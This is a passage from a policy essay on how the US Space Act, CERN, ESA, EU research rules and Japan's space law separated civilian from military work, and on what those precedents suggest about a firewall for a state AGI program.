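The arrangement's first political scare came in 1961. A leaked letter from the Air Force chief of staff, General Thomas White, had predicted that NASA would be closely associated, "if not eventually combined with the military". Then Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, gave the Air Force nearly all of his department's space development. Overton Brooks, who chaired the House space committee, called hearings and wrote to President Kennedy. White testified that he had only wanted his staff to cooperate better with NASA. The committee pushed Kennedy into a public commitment without any court or formal appeal. On the last day of the hearings, he replied that he had no intention of subordinating NASA to the Defense Department.

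In late 1962 McNamara proposed moving NASA's Gemini spacecraft program to the Defense Department, but NASA talked him out of it. A few months later a NASA official warned him that sharing a spacecraft with the military might conflict with the Space Act, because NASA was not supposed to develop weapons. McNamara replied scornfully that he would change the law if necessary.

### What the Act prevented

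The Act helped prevent the armed forces from running American space exploration, a substantial achievement given the situation in 1957. NASA kept human spaceflight, acquired its own rocket builders and did not have to take orders from the Air Force.

The Act deserves only part of the credit, though. Section 102(b) let the President decide which activities counted as defense, and both Eisenhower and Kennedy wanted a strong civilian agency. A president who preferred the Air Force could legally have called human spaceflight a defense activity. It also helped the civilian side that the Air Force had trouble justifying its own human spaceflight projects. Day concludes that the Air Force tried for more than a decade and could find no cost-effective reason to put people in orbit.

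The Act did not limit what the Defense Department could do in space on its own, because section 102(b) left defense activities to the department. Eisenhower insisted in 1960 that the department had ample authority outside the Act to build space weapons and use space for defense, and that nothing in the Act should reduce it. Military space programs grew alongside NASA. Spires (2007), in *Beyond Horizons*, a history written for the Air Force, credits NASA's absorption of Army and Navy units with leaving the Air Force pre-eminent in military space. The Act also did not bar NASA from secret work with the reconnaissance agencies.

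The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Title 51* (2023), the current code of space law, keeps the test for sorting activities between agencies and the instruction to share discoveries. It drops as obsolete the reference to the section that set up the Council. The President still decides which agency gets an activity, but now without the Council's advice.

### Civilian agencies that make weapons

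Congress had another model available in 1958, the Atomic Energy Commission, which it had created in 1946 to take control of atomic energy from the Army. Civilians ran the commission, which designed and built the country's nuclear weapons as well as supporting research and nuclear power. Civilian control determined who directed the weapons work but did not separate it from the rest. NASA had close ties to the commission. NASA's first Administrator, T. Keith Glennan, was a former member, and the Space Act allowed NASA's staff access to the commission's secret data on space work. The important difference for a firewall is that Congress did not ask NASA to build missiles.

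The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has the same mixture of work. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to build a shared AI platform for research, and the department has published 26 challenges for it, on subjects from critical minerals to biotechnology. Seven concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Some are defensive, such as detecting a radiological attack or tracing recovered nuclear material to its source. Others serve the arsenal directly. One would use AI to search decades of records from weapons tests and classified experiments, and another would speed up the handover from nuclear weapons designers to manufacturers.

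Nuclear Engineering International instead counts three challenges on weapons development and deterrence and another seven on civil nuclear energy. The two counts need not conflict, because "national security" is a wider category than "weapons development". The military share of the same published list is 12% under the narrower category and 27% under the wider one, before considering challenges with both kinds of use. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at one of the weapons laboratories, told Scientific American that much of the remaining science is dual-use too. Particle accelerators, for example, can help reveal how particles behave inside a weapon.

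The program's organization doesn't separate the two either. The Department of Energy (2026) says that its science offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, its branch responsible for warheads, coordinate the work across all 17 national laboratories. A Department of Energy fact sheet describes joint teams with "shared governance". The Institute for Progress's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* explains that the planned platform would support all 26 challenges and serve the wider scientific community.

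There are good reasons to use a single platform, since the department has the computers, the data and people with clearances, and a second platform would be expensive. But if a state AGI program grew out of Genesis, a civilian agency would lead it and weapons designers would be among its users from the first day. A firewall would have to separate civilian work from weapons work within the department.

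### Applying the 1958 test to a general-purpose model

Suppose Congress copied section 102(b) into an AGI statute and replaced "aeronautical and space activities" with "artificial intelligence activities". The table applies the two halves of the test to work such a program would do.

| Activity | "Peculiar to" military work? | "Primarily associated with" it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the general base model | No | Depends on whether one looks at users, funding or motive |
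| Fine-tuning on targeting data | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning to plan supply routes | No | Depends on the customer |
| Testing whether the model can break into computer networks | No | Unclear: a safety test and weapons research may be the same experiment |
| Running a hosted service with some military accounts | No | Probably not, if one counts queries |
| Making training more efficient | No | Probably not, though every later military model benefits |

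The test works for the obvious weapons job but is unclear for the base model, which is the most important item on the list. Suppose the Defense Department pays 55% of the training cost and later sends 10% of the queries, and the statute's preamble cites competition with China as the reason for the program. The training run would be civilian if judged by use but military if judged by funding or motive. The phrase "primarily associated with" doesn't specify which measure applies, so a president could choose whichever supports the result he wants.

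The parenthesis about research makes this worse. A Secretary of Defense could argue that the armed forces cannot make "effective provision" for defense without the most capable model available, and that training one is therefore defense research. This would sound quite reasonable for AGI, whereas a similar argument about every large rocket would have sounded strained in 1958, since the military had no use for Saturn.

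Space projects were also easier to divide between civilian and military agencies. A capsule, a booster and a spy satellite are separate objects with separate budgets, and officials usually know what each one is for before they build it. A single base model has many uses, some of which its developers may discover only after training. An assignment made at the start might look wrong a year later, and the 1958 wording doesn't specify whether a newly found military ability should move the project to another department.

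Eisenhower faced a similar problem with rockets, because NASA and the Defense Department often needed the same ones. In his 1960 message he proposed that the President assign each new launch vehicle to one agency for development, whatever its intended use, and that this assignment should "in no way determine responsibility for its use". The same rule would suit a base model, because a civilian agency could train it without anyone having to decide whether the model was mainly civilian. But the rule only settles who develops the technology, while a firewall for AGI has to control its use.

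A statute that copied the Space Act faithfully would give the military a legal argument for getting an AGI program's weights and a way to press it. The argument would come from the sharing clause, which covers discoveries. A discovery in rocketry was usually a design or a measurement, which the Air Force still had to turn into hardware. But the most valuable "discovery" of an AGI program is the set of weights, which a defense agency could use at once. If the civilian agency refused to hand over the weights, the Secretary of Defense could call that a "failure to act" and appeal to the President.

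The drafters could fix some of this. They could name the base model in the civilian agency's remit, so that nobody has to apply the "primarily" test to it. They could limit the sharing clause to hosted access and published research. They could also take the waiting period from section 302, which gave Congress a say over transfers to NASA, and apply it to any transfer of weights to a defense agency. The President would have to report the plan to Congress and wait 60 days. Congress could no longer block the transfer by a resolution of the two houses, because the Supreme Court struck down that kind of legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. It would have to pass a law, almost certainly over a presidential veto. Even so, the delay would prevent a quiet handover and give a committee chairman time to do what Brooks did.

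### Proposals for an Apollo program for AI

Advocates of a national AI effort can point to the Apollo program as a civilian alternative to the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, make the case in detail in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They estimate that each program took about 0.4% of national output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, so they see the two models as differing more in character than in size.

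They argue mainly that a secret, military-led program would make the public suspicious of AI, as they think the association with bombs did with nuclear power, and would concentrate power in a few hands. They also argue that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it first. Their program would therefore pay for AI education, help small businesses adopt the technology, and fund uses in health care and schools. It would also support safety research, alternatives to today's dominant designs, new energy supplies and a national data infrastructure. They expect a peaceful, scientific framing to reduce the danger of a militarized race with China.

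Chessen and Martell propose civilian leadership without a firewall. They want the program to strengthen national security, and the data infrastructure would support both defense and civilian applications. They praise Apollo for technologies that had both military and civilian uses. They name no lead agency and propose no restriction on how the armed forces may use the resulting system.

That omission weakens the diplomatic argument. A Chinese official judging whether an American AGI program was peaceful would care less about who ran it than about who could use the model. Openness could help show who ran the program, since foreign observers could read the budget and talk to the scientists, but it would not help much to show who could use the model if the Pentagon had a copy of the weights on a classified network.

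A more serious problem with the Apollo comparison is that the spacecraft that reached the moon had little military use. Kennedy wanted the landing for prestige, which a public program under civilian management served best, and the Air Force lost very little when NASA kept it. AGI would be useful to every part of the defense establishment, so a civilian agency would have to refuse the military something it badly wanted, which NASA never had to do in running Apollo.

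## Charter bans on military work: CERN, the European Space Agency and EU research

The Space Act divided activities between NASA and the Defense Department. A charter can go further and forbid an organization from doing any military work. Europe has three long-standing examples: CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; the European Space Agency (ESA); and the European Union's research program. Their bans are worded differently, and the wording has affected how well each has lasted.

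### Four ways to word a ban

A drafter can define the forbidden work by its purpose, the activity itself, who pays for it or who uses the result.

A purpose clause commits an organization to an aim, such as ESA's "exclusively peaceful purposes". An activity clause forbids staff to do certain work, as CERN's does. A funding clause keeps defense money out or confines it to a separate budget. A user clause restricts who may use the results after they leave the organization. One of the closest examples to a user clause is at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), a collection of papers by scientists, quotes the institute's declaration that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". This limits the kind of use but does not exclude armies by name.

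Suppose a civilian AGI program fine-tunes a model to predict how much blood each hospital will need and to plan the deliveries. An army first uses the hosted model, unchanged and free of charge, to supply field hospitals. It then pays the program to add routes that avoid enemy fire. Finally, it obtains the weights and fine-tunes its own copy to plan ammunition deliveries.

| Clause | Unchanged model supplies field hospitals | Army pays for routes that avoid enemy fire | Army fine-tunes its own copy for ammunition |
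|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: "for exclusively peaceful purposes" | Depends on what "peaceful" means | Depends on what "peaceful" means | Also depends on whether the army's purpose counts as the program's |
| Activity: "no work for military requirements" | Permits it, since the program did no work for the army | Forbids it | Probably permits it, since the army does the work |
| Funding: "no money from defense agencies" | Permits it | Forbids it, unless a civilian budget pays | Permits it |
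| User: "no use by armed forces" | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it, but the program can't stop it once the army has the weights |

Only the user clause clearly covers all three stages, but it would also bar an army hospital treating earthquake victims from using the model. The activity clause is easier to police because the program's own records show what its staff did. It does not restrict what an army does with a finished product, which is the main concern with a general-purpose model. A funding clause is simple to audit but easy to satisfy, since a government can pay for the army's feature from a civilian budget.

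The purpose clause depends on what "peaceful" means. If it means non-military, the clause excludes all three stages, at least where the program helps. If it means non-aggressive, the clause allows the army's field hospitals, safer routes and probably ammunition, as long as the government considers the war defensive, which governments nearly always do.

### CERN's ban and its duty to publish

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* says the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires CERN to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available. European governments signed the Convention in 1953, when nuclear research had an obvious military association.

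The duty to publish helps enforce the ban. It makes CERN a poor contractor for a defense ministry, which usually wants an advantage over its rivals and would lose it once the results were published. It also makes secret work conspicuous, because a hidden military project would use staff, money and machine time without producing papers, alongside colleagues from many countries. A member state that suspected such a project could ask to see the results and would not have to prove what a physicist intended.

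The requirement to publish also places little burden on CERN's scientists, because they want to publish anyway. Rules need less supervision when people have their own reasons to follow them.

Publication does not restrict later use, though. CERN released the World Wide Web's software for anyone to use in 1993, and every modern army uses the Web. This did not breach Article II, because CERN had not built the Web to meet a military requirement.

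CERN's ban on military work has been easier to keep because Article II limits the organization to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", and armed forces have had little use for findings such as the Higgs boson. CERN is therefore good evidence that such a ban can last seventy years, but its record does little to show that one would survive determined demand from defense ministries.

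An AGI program that copied the duty to publish would defeat its own purpose, because publishing its weights would let every army in the world take them, including the ones its government feared most. It could instead publish the name of each customer, the computing time each one received and a description of every fine-tuning job. That would expose a large military project, though perhaps not a small fine-tuning job.

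### "Exclusively peaceful purposes"

ESA's founders modeled it on CERN with two main changes, according to *Space and Security Policy in Europe* (2003), an ESA-funded study by the Istituto Affari Internazionali. Governments would control the decisions, and each member's industry would receive contracts in proportion to that member's contribution.

Under Article II of its 1975 Convention, the European Space Agency promotes cooperation in space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes". The article does not mention armed forces or define "peaceful". The preamble uses the same phrase for the European space program as a whole. The Convention came into force on 30 October 1980, when France ratified it.

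For its first decades, ESA acted as if "exclusively peaceful purposes" in its convention meant non-military. The Istituto Affari Internazionali describes the agency as "excluded de facto from any military activity". Member states put their research, industry and education ministries in charge of it, and countries with military space programs ran them nationally.

In practice, ESA's early rule against military work limited the programs it designed for itself but did not stop a defense ministry from using its rocket or test equipment. Ariane, the rocket that ESA developed, launched the Helios-1 military reconnaissance satellites, and ESA's technical center in the Netherlands tested Helios-1 before launch. France had wanted a European rocket partly to gain access to intelligence from orbit.

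### Galileo, Earth observation and the first reinterpretation

The pressure to read the clause more loosely came largely from two projects ESA shared with the European Union. One was Galileo, a satellite navigation system that officially began in 1999 as an alternative to the American GPS. The other was a program to monitor the environment from space, then called GMES and now Copernicus.

Defense ministries were reluctant to support Galileo because it began as a civilian project. But a civilian navigation signal can also guide missiles. The plans included an encrypted service for governments, the Public Regulated Service, with specifications close to those of the American military signal. In 2003 Europe's governments had still not settled who would control access to it.

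The environmental program changed as officials broadened the meaning of the "S" in its name, which stood for security. In 1998 it meant environmental security. Officials then extended it to the security "of individuals and nations" and renamed the subject "environment and security". By 2001 ESA and the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted studies for the program to consider the EU's list of crisis missions, which ranged from humanitarian aid to combat.

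ESA could take part more easily because it managed research and development while the EU handled strategy, including the question of military use. ESA's engineers could build the satellites without anyone at ESA deciding whether soldiers should use them. A state AGI program could drift toward military use in the same way if a civilian laboratory trained the model and another body decided who received it.

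Officials then still thought the Convention was an obstacle to defense work. In November 2000, Carl Bildt, the former Swedish prime minister, and two colleagues proposed in a report to ESA that the agency extend its work to defense. In 2001 a joint task force of ESA and the Commission asked for a review of ESA's role in security. According to the Istituto Affari Internazionali, ESA had no such role at the time "due to the founding principles of the Agency itself".

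By November 2003, ESA had officially reviewed the meaning of its Convention and concluded that the text, with Article II unchanged, did not restrict its capacity to run defense and security programs. ESA also set up a system of security clearances.

The Istituto Affari Internazionali welcomed the new reading, which would save Europe from paying for a second, military space agency. In its study, the institute also objected on practical grounds to ESA's old distinction. Troops, journalists and aid workers can use the same satellite in the same place at the same time, so "the use and the user" determine whether it is military. The institute used this point to argue for letting ESA do both civilian and military work, but it is also a good argument for a user clause.

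For two decades the wider reading drew fairly little public attention. ESA agreed on a framework for cooperation with the European Defence Agency, an EU body, in 2011. A paper on ESA published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA (2018), repeated the phrase "exclusively peaceful purposes" and tied its meaning to the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. ESA's public image hardly changed. According to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025), ESA presented itself as purely civil for its first 50 years and disavowed any connection with defense.

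### What ministers adopted at Bremen

ESA prepared the change openly. In June 2025 its Council of member states passed an enabling resolution for a program named European Resilience from Space (ESA, 2025). In a speech to the same meeting, published by the European Commission, EU defense and space commissioner Andrius Kubilius described two systems that the EU was developing with ESA. One would add navigation satellites in low orbit to make Galileo more robust, notably for sensitive government users. The other would take very detailed pictures of the Earth as often as every 30 minutes. Europe's existing systems did so at most once a day.

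Ministers from ESA's 23 member states met in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025 and approved a resolution titled "Elevating the Future of Europe through Space". The extract that ESA showed to the press describes the agency's framework as suitable for developing space technologies and systems "for security and defence and to implement corresponding activities".

The limit to non-aggressive uses appears in the announcement by ESA (2025) but not in that extract, which omits some words. In the announcement, ESA claims a "clear mandate for use of space applications for non-aggressive defence purposes" and calls this a historic change.

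The ministers also committed €1.35 billion over three years to the Resilience program, according to Breaking Defense, or about 6% of the €22.3 billion that members committed to ESA in total. Members kept subscriptions open for another year so that governments could add more. The program is optional, which probably made the change easier to accept, since a government with doubts about defense work could decline to pay for it without blocking it for everyone else.

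ESA also signed a letter of intent with Poland to consider hosting a center there for security and dual-use (civilian and military) applications.

### What followed in 2026

Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, told a conference in Brussels in January that a growing share of national contributions came from defense ministries. He also promised internal adjustments to win more trust from the defense community, according to Key4biz's *Spazio, Aschbacher (Esa): “Autonomia è urgenza per l’Europa”*.

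On 30 January ESA named the head of a new Directorate for Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity, whose job includes serving the security and defense priorities of member states, the EU and defense agencies. The announcement prompted the journalist Andrew Parsonson to ask ESA, for his article *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?*, how this fitted Article II. ESA replied that the phrase "exclusively peaceful" "prohibits aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace", and that ESA and its members had "consistently" interpreted it in line with international law.

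The Council approved a joint study with the European Defence Agency in March, and the two agencies signed the arrangement on 22 April. They will share the cost equally and take up to 18 months to identify what Europe's armed forces and security services lack in Earth observation. The Brussels Times' *ESA, EDA join forces to boost Europe’s Earth observation capabilities* (2026) quotes Aschbacher calling the agreement a move "from intent to delivery". Aviation Week's *European Earth Observation Requirements Sign-Off Could Spur Extra Cash* reports that European officials approved the main performance requirements in June for an Earth observation program to meet security needs.

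ESA's claim of consistency is roughly true of the period since 2003 but hard to reconcile with its history as a whole. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson interviewed, thinks ESA has accepted defensive military purposes for at least 20 years, though she says the agency stayed out of security and defense in its early years. The 2001 task force would have had no reason to ask for a review if everyone had already agreed that the Convention allowed such work. And a mandate can hardly be a historic change if the agency's limits have stayed the same. The most charitable account is that ESA began reading the Convention more broadly around 2003 and changed its practice to match in 2025.

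### Was the reinterpretation legitimate?

ESA's defenders have a respectable legal argument. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words in context, but they also consider later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning. The parties to ESA's convention are its member states, which have voted for programs with defense aspects and explicitly endorsed such work in Bremen. If they all agree on what the convention means, outsiders have little standing to correct them.

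The wider reading also has support outside ESA. The International Institute of Space Law's *Peaceful Purposes* notes that general international law defines peace in relation to defense, which has led some scholars to conclude that "peaceful purposes" means only non-aggressive. Others think the phrase must require more in space than the ordinary law on the use of force does.

There is also a security argument, since European governments worry about Russian threats to their satellites and about depending on a less reliable United States. Aschbacher pointed out in January that Russia attacked the satellite network Viasat before invading Ukraine. In the Robert Schuman Foundation's *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*, he argued that most space activities can serve both civilian and defense purposes. Parsonson, who regrets the change, concedes that there may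 be no alternative. The French and German space agencies have national mandates, and the EU's own space agency relies on ESA to build its main systems.

The best argument against the new reading is that it makes the clause almost redundant, because the UN Charter already forbids every state to commit aggression. Persoz (2023) argues that equating "peaceful purposes" with that prohibition "empties the principle". ESA's founders did not need the word "exclusively" if they wanted only to promise that the agency would not help to start a war. Blount (2019), in *The Shifting Sands of Space Security*, makes a related argument about space law in general. He argues that for most of the space age "peaceful purposes" included principles that went beyond non-aggression, and that state practice is eroding them.

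ESA's appeal to the Outer Space Treaty is also weaker than it looks. Article IV reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and forbids military bases, weapons tests and maneuvers there. That ban covers even defensive bases, so where the treaty uses ESA's phrase, it excludes a good deal of activity that is not aggressive. This doesn't settle the matter, because the treaty is more permissive about satellites in orbit, where ESA does most of its work.

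The procedural objection deserves more weight. All member states must accept any amendment to the main text of the Convention, and many would need their parliaments' approval. The Council can amend some provisions in the annexes by itself, and ESA lists resolutions that did so, but Article II is in the main text. Governments got the effect of an amendment by reading the article differently, without asking their parliaments. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that states' later practice can help interpret a treaty but is not generally accepted as a way to amend it. Whether ESA went beyond interpretation depends on what the founders meant by "peaceful", which the Convention does not define.

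Disputes over the meaning of the ESA Convention go to arbitration, but only member states and the agency can bring them. A scientist who joined ESA because it was civilian cannot bring one. Japan, which had similar wording for its own space program, at least passed a law when it changed its policy.

The change may also harm ESA's civilian work. Parsonson fears that defense will crowd out exploration. He reports that members pledged €167 million to the Earth observation part of the Resilience program, against a target of €100 million, while human and robotic exploration received just over €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion sought. These figures are weak evidence at best, because exploration still received more than the €2.7 billion of the previous three years, before adjusting for inflation. He also worries that an enemy may treat ESA's installations as military targets, which is a normal risk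 for equipment that armed forces use.

### The EU's civil-only research rule

The EU has changed course more openly. Its research program for 2021 to 2027, Horizon Europe, has a budget of about €95 billion and funds universities, companies and institutes across the continent. The founding regulation requires the research to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications", as did the rules of the previous program, Horizon 2020.

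This is an activity clause that applies only to the aim of the funded project. A team can develop a sensor or an algorithm that an army might later want, as long as the project itself pursues a civilian application. Grant recipients generally own their results and can later sell them to a defense ministry. In the medical logistics example, the EU could pay for the hospital model but not for the routes that avoid enemy fire, and the rule would not stop the army from buying the finished product.

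The Horizon regulation supports its activity clause with a funding clause that forbids transfers between its budget and the European Defence Fund. The EU pays for defense research through this separate fund, which started with about €8 billion for the same seven years. The separation gives military research its own budget, which legislators can see and vote on, and keeps defense projects from competing with cancer research for the same grants. It does not reduce the EU's military research.

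In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper with three options for dual-use research. It could improve the existing arrangements, drop the civil-only rule in selected parts of the next program, or create a separate fund for dual-use work. In July 2025 it proposed a €175 billion successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034 that would be open to dual-use projects.

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. In September 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was still presenting the wider budget for those years as a proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *Satellites shape security and commerce as EU intensifies space investments*. That budget would put €131 billion for defense, security and space in a separate competitiveness fund. A civil focus therefore remains the general rule for the current program, which runs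 until the end of 2027.

Supporters of the change can argue that the rule wastes money because Europe pays twice to develop technologies with both civilian and military uses. Opponents worry about secrecy, international cooperation and researchers who do not want to work for the military. In a statement for a German association of scientists who study disarmament, Thea Riebe and Jürgen Altmann oppose undermining the separation of civilian and military research. The statement appears in the 2025 collection on civil clauses.

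Opponents of the EU proposal have a text to oppose and can try to win a vote on it, whereas ESA's critics had no such text or vote in 2003. This is partly because EU research programs run on a seven-year cycle. A civil-only rule expires with its program, so lawmakers must renew it, change it or drop it in public. A treaty clause with no expiry date can be weaker than it looks, because governments can keep the wording for decades while they change what the organization does.

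### A clause that is harder to reinterpret

An AGI charter could avoid ESA's ambiguity by defining its terms. It might forbid the program to "develop, adapt or supply systems for any armed force or intelligence agency, for offensive or defensive purposes". That wording combines an activity clause with a user clause and prevents arguments over what "peaceful" means. "Supply" covers both the model's weights and the hosted service.

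A ban this broad would be hard to defend in a legislature because it would stop the program from helping a military hospital or finding flaws in the software that protects a country's missile warning system. Drafters could allow named exceptions, such as medical care and disaster relief, and require a new vote to add another. Without exceptions, officials would have a good reason to interpret the clause loosely the first time it blocked something harmless.

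The charter should also name who decides what the clause means. ESA's member governments interpreted the agency's restriction themselves, and they also wanted the defense work. An AGI charter could give the decision to a court or an independent body, let the program's scientists bring complaints, and require an amendment for any new category of military use.

A legislature could still change the charter, but it would have to do so by a recorded vote. In ESA's case, that would have meant asking the parliaments of neutral countries such as Austria, Ireland and Switzerland whether they wanted to belong to a space agency that works for defense ministries.

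## Japan's peaceful-use rule for space and how it was reversed

In 2008 Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a law that ended a 39-year-old rule keeping the country's space program non-military. For more than twenty of those years, governments had been making exceptions to the rule without changing its wording.

### The texts of 1969

The rule dates from the creation of the National Space Development Agency (NASDA), which would build Japan's satellites and large rockets. On 9 May 1969 the House of Representatives, the Diet's lower house, unanimously resolved to limit Japan's development and use of space to peaceful purposes. ISDP's *The Evolution of Japan's Space Strategy* traces the resolution to Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war, and to postwar antimilitarism. Nakano (2018), in *A History of Postponing Problems*, also points to the Vietnam War and the end of the Prague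 Spring, and suspects that emotion outweighed practical argument.

Three more texts followed that summer.

| Text | Whom it covered | Kind of force |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution of the House of Representatives, 9 May | The whole government | Political |
| Additional resolution of the upper house | The whole government | Political |
| NASDA law, 23 June | NASDA only | Statute |
| Exchange of notes with the United States, 31 July | Japanese users of American rocket technology | Agreement between governments |

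Japan's upper house wanted space work to follow principles of independence, democracy, disclosure and international cooperation, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Basic Space Law stirs concern over expanded military use*. The NASDA law, translated in UNOOSA's *Selected Examples of National Laws Governing Space Activities*, required the agency to develop and launch satellites "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Under the 1969 exchange of notes on space cooperation, Japan could use American rocket technology only for peaceful purposes. Each export application had to come with a Japanese government document showing that the technology was for a government agency or one of its contractors.

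Neither the lower house's resolution nor the NASDA law defined "peaceful". Later Diet resolutions and government answers established that it meant non-military, according to Hashimoto's *On Japan's Use of Space for Security*, a paper for the defense ministry's research institute. At first the government applied this so strictly that it did not let the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's armed forces, use space at all.

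A resolution of one house states what its members want, but it creates no offense and nobody can enforce it in court. It carries political weight because the cabinet needs the confidence of the House of Representatives, and this resolution carried more than most. According to SpaceNews, politicians honored it because of its association with Article 9.

The clause in the NASDA law did have legal force, but it applied only to that agency. Japan had no general statute on space, as Hashimoto points out, so no space law stopped the armed forces from buying or using a satellite. They were restrained only by the resolution and the government's interpretation of it.

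### The general-use doctrine

The government changed that interpretation in 1985. The navy wanted receivers for an American military communications satellite, and the cabinet had to explain to the Diet how this complied with the resolution. It said the Self-Defense Forces could use satellites of a kind already in general use, and others with similar functions, but still could not use a satellite directly to kill or destroy. According to SpaceNews, this allowed the forces to buy commercial space services such as satellite communications.

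This was reasonable, since a strict ban would have absurdly denied soldiers a service that any company could buy. But it meant that the rule only delayed military use. The forces could have a technology once civilians had adopted it, so the limit rose automatically as the market improved.

A similar doctrine would do little to protect a civilian AGI program. If the program's model were nine months ahead of anything companies sell, the doctrine would keep it from the armed forces for about nine months, until similar models were in general use. American security agencies already have orders to adopt the best commercial models promptly, so from the first day the exception for technology in general use would cover most of what they wanted.

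### Information-gathering satellites

On 31 August 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan. By the end of the year the cabinet had decided to build reconnaissance satellites. It called them "information-gathering satellites", gave them disaster monitoring as a second task, and put them under the cabinet's own office instead of the defense establishment.

The general-use doctrine made this possible, because companies were about to sell fairly sharp satellite images. It also limited how good Japan's own satellites could be. Tansa's *Buying Policy* quotes a complaint by Keidanren, the main business federation, that the doctrine had constrained the satellite Japan launched in 2003.

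NASDA developed and launched the first of these satellites while its law still confined it to "exclusively" peaceful purposes, but the same law allowed it to build and launch satellites on behalf of others. The agency did not have to decide whether it was doing military work, because its customer was a civilian office and the government had already broadened its reading of "peaceful" to cover the satellites. In *Transformation of Japanese Space Policy*, Maeda (2009), a critic of the eventual change in the law, sees two decades of inconsistency before the change.

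### The Basic Space Law of 2008

Keidanren called the 1969 resolution an obstacle to security in June 2006. On 20 June 2007, the governing Liberal Democratic Party and its partner New Komeito introduced a bill. According to Aoki (2010), the bill's main purposes included promoting a commercial space industry and relaxing the definition of "peaceful use" from non-military to non-aggressive, the same change that the European Space Agency made by interpretation.

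The largest opposition party, the Democratic Party of Japan, then joined as a sponsor. On 9 May 2008, 39 years to the day after the resolution, a lower-house committee voted to reverse it, VOA reported. The committee finished with the new bill within a few hours of receiving it, according to The Japan Times' *Misguided use of space* (2008). According to "The World and Japan" Database, the Diet enacted the law on 21 May, and it took effect on 27 August.

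The *Basic Space Act* (2008), available in English from Japanese Law Translation, reversed the old position. Article 2, headed "Peaceful Use of Outer Space", requires Japan to follow the space treaties and the "pacifist principles" of its constitution, but drops the earlier word "exclusively". Article 3 puts national security among the aims of space work. Article 14 requires the government to take the measures needed to promote space activities that contribute to national security, which the government had once forbidden.

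The law also changed who made the decisions by creating a Space Development Strategy Headquarters. The Prime Minister leads it, and every cabinet minister is a member, including the defense minister. Article 23 calls for appropriate management of space information, whereas the upper house had asked for disclosure in 1969.

Defenders of the law said Japan was keeping to a principle of "nonaggression", as The Japan Times' *New space policy result of regional tensions* (2008) reported. One told SpaceNews that the change should serve self-defense only and that Japan did not want to alarm its neighbors. NPI, a Tokyo policy institute, later described the result as military use within an exclusively defensive posture. Article 2 of the space law gives this view some support by referring to the constitution, whose Article 9 restricts Japan more than the UN Charter restricts other states. Article 2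 therefore promises more than ESA does, since ESA says only that it will not help with aggression.

Critics objected to the law's wording and to how quickly the Diet passed it. The Hiroshima center's article called "nonaggression" vague, and the law never uses the term. Each house spent about two hours on the bill, according to Japan Press Weekly, an outlet close to the Japanese Communist Party. The party proposed deleting the words on national security and adding the principles of independence, democracy and openness. The Japan Times noted that the Diet had avoided discussing whether the law was constitutional.

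Four hours of debate was very little for a policy that old, but a longer debate would probably have ended the same way because the three sponsors dominated both houses. The objection to the wording has proved stronger. Article 2 of the space law takes its limit from the constitution, and the cabinet largely decides what the constitution means in defense matters. In July 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 of the constitution to let Japan help defend an ally in some circumstances. That presumably widened what Japan could do in space without any amendment to the space law.

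### The change to JAXA's charter

The 2008 law left one barrier in place, a clause in the charter of the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA), which was formed in 2003 when NASDA merged with two other bodies. Article 4 of the *Law concerning Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency* (2002) confined the agency's space work, but not its aeronautical research, to "only" peaceful purposes. SpaceNews reported that, until the Diet changed the clause, JAXA could not develop specifically military space programs.

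The Basic Space Law required a review of JAXA within about a year, but the amendment took four years. In January 2012, an expert panel recommended dropping JAXA's peaceful-use limit, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Panel proposes 'peace purpose only' provision be deleted from space law* (2012). The lower house approved the bill in June, though the Communist and Social Democratic parties opposed it. The amended JAXA law gives the date of the change as 27 June 2012.

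The Diet replaced the peaceful-use clause in JAXA's charter with a reference to the general space law. In Japanese Law Translation's current text of the JAXA law, the agency does its space work in accordance with the principles on "the peaceful use of space" in Article 2 of the Basic Space Act. Critics had warned that peaceful use would disappear from the charter, and SpaceNews described the change as a removal. The charter still mentions peaceful use, but it no longer sets a separate limit for JAXA and now permits whatever the general law permits.

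Other changes gave the cabinet more control over JAXA. The science ministry had overseen the agency through a Space Activities Commission, whose consent it needed to appoint JAXA's president. The current law doesn't require that consent. The 2012 legislation moved planning and budgeting to the Cabinet Office. Ministers must base JAXA's goals on the government's space plan, so a government that wants the agency to do more military work can write that into the plan.

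### Why the rule gave way

The missile threat explains the satellites well but the 2008 law less well. The cabinet decided on the satellites within months of the North Korean launch, while the law came ten years after it, when Japan already had the satellites. China's destruction of a satellite in a 2007 test was closer in time to the law, and VOA's report mentions the alarm it caused in Tokyo. But Keidanren had already asked for the change the year before the test.

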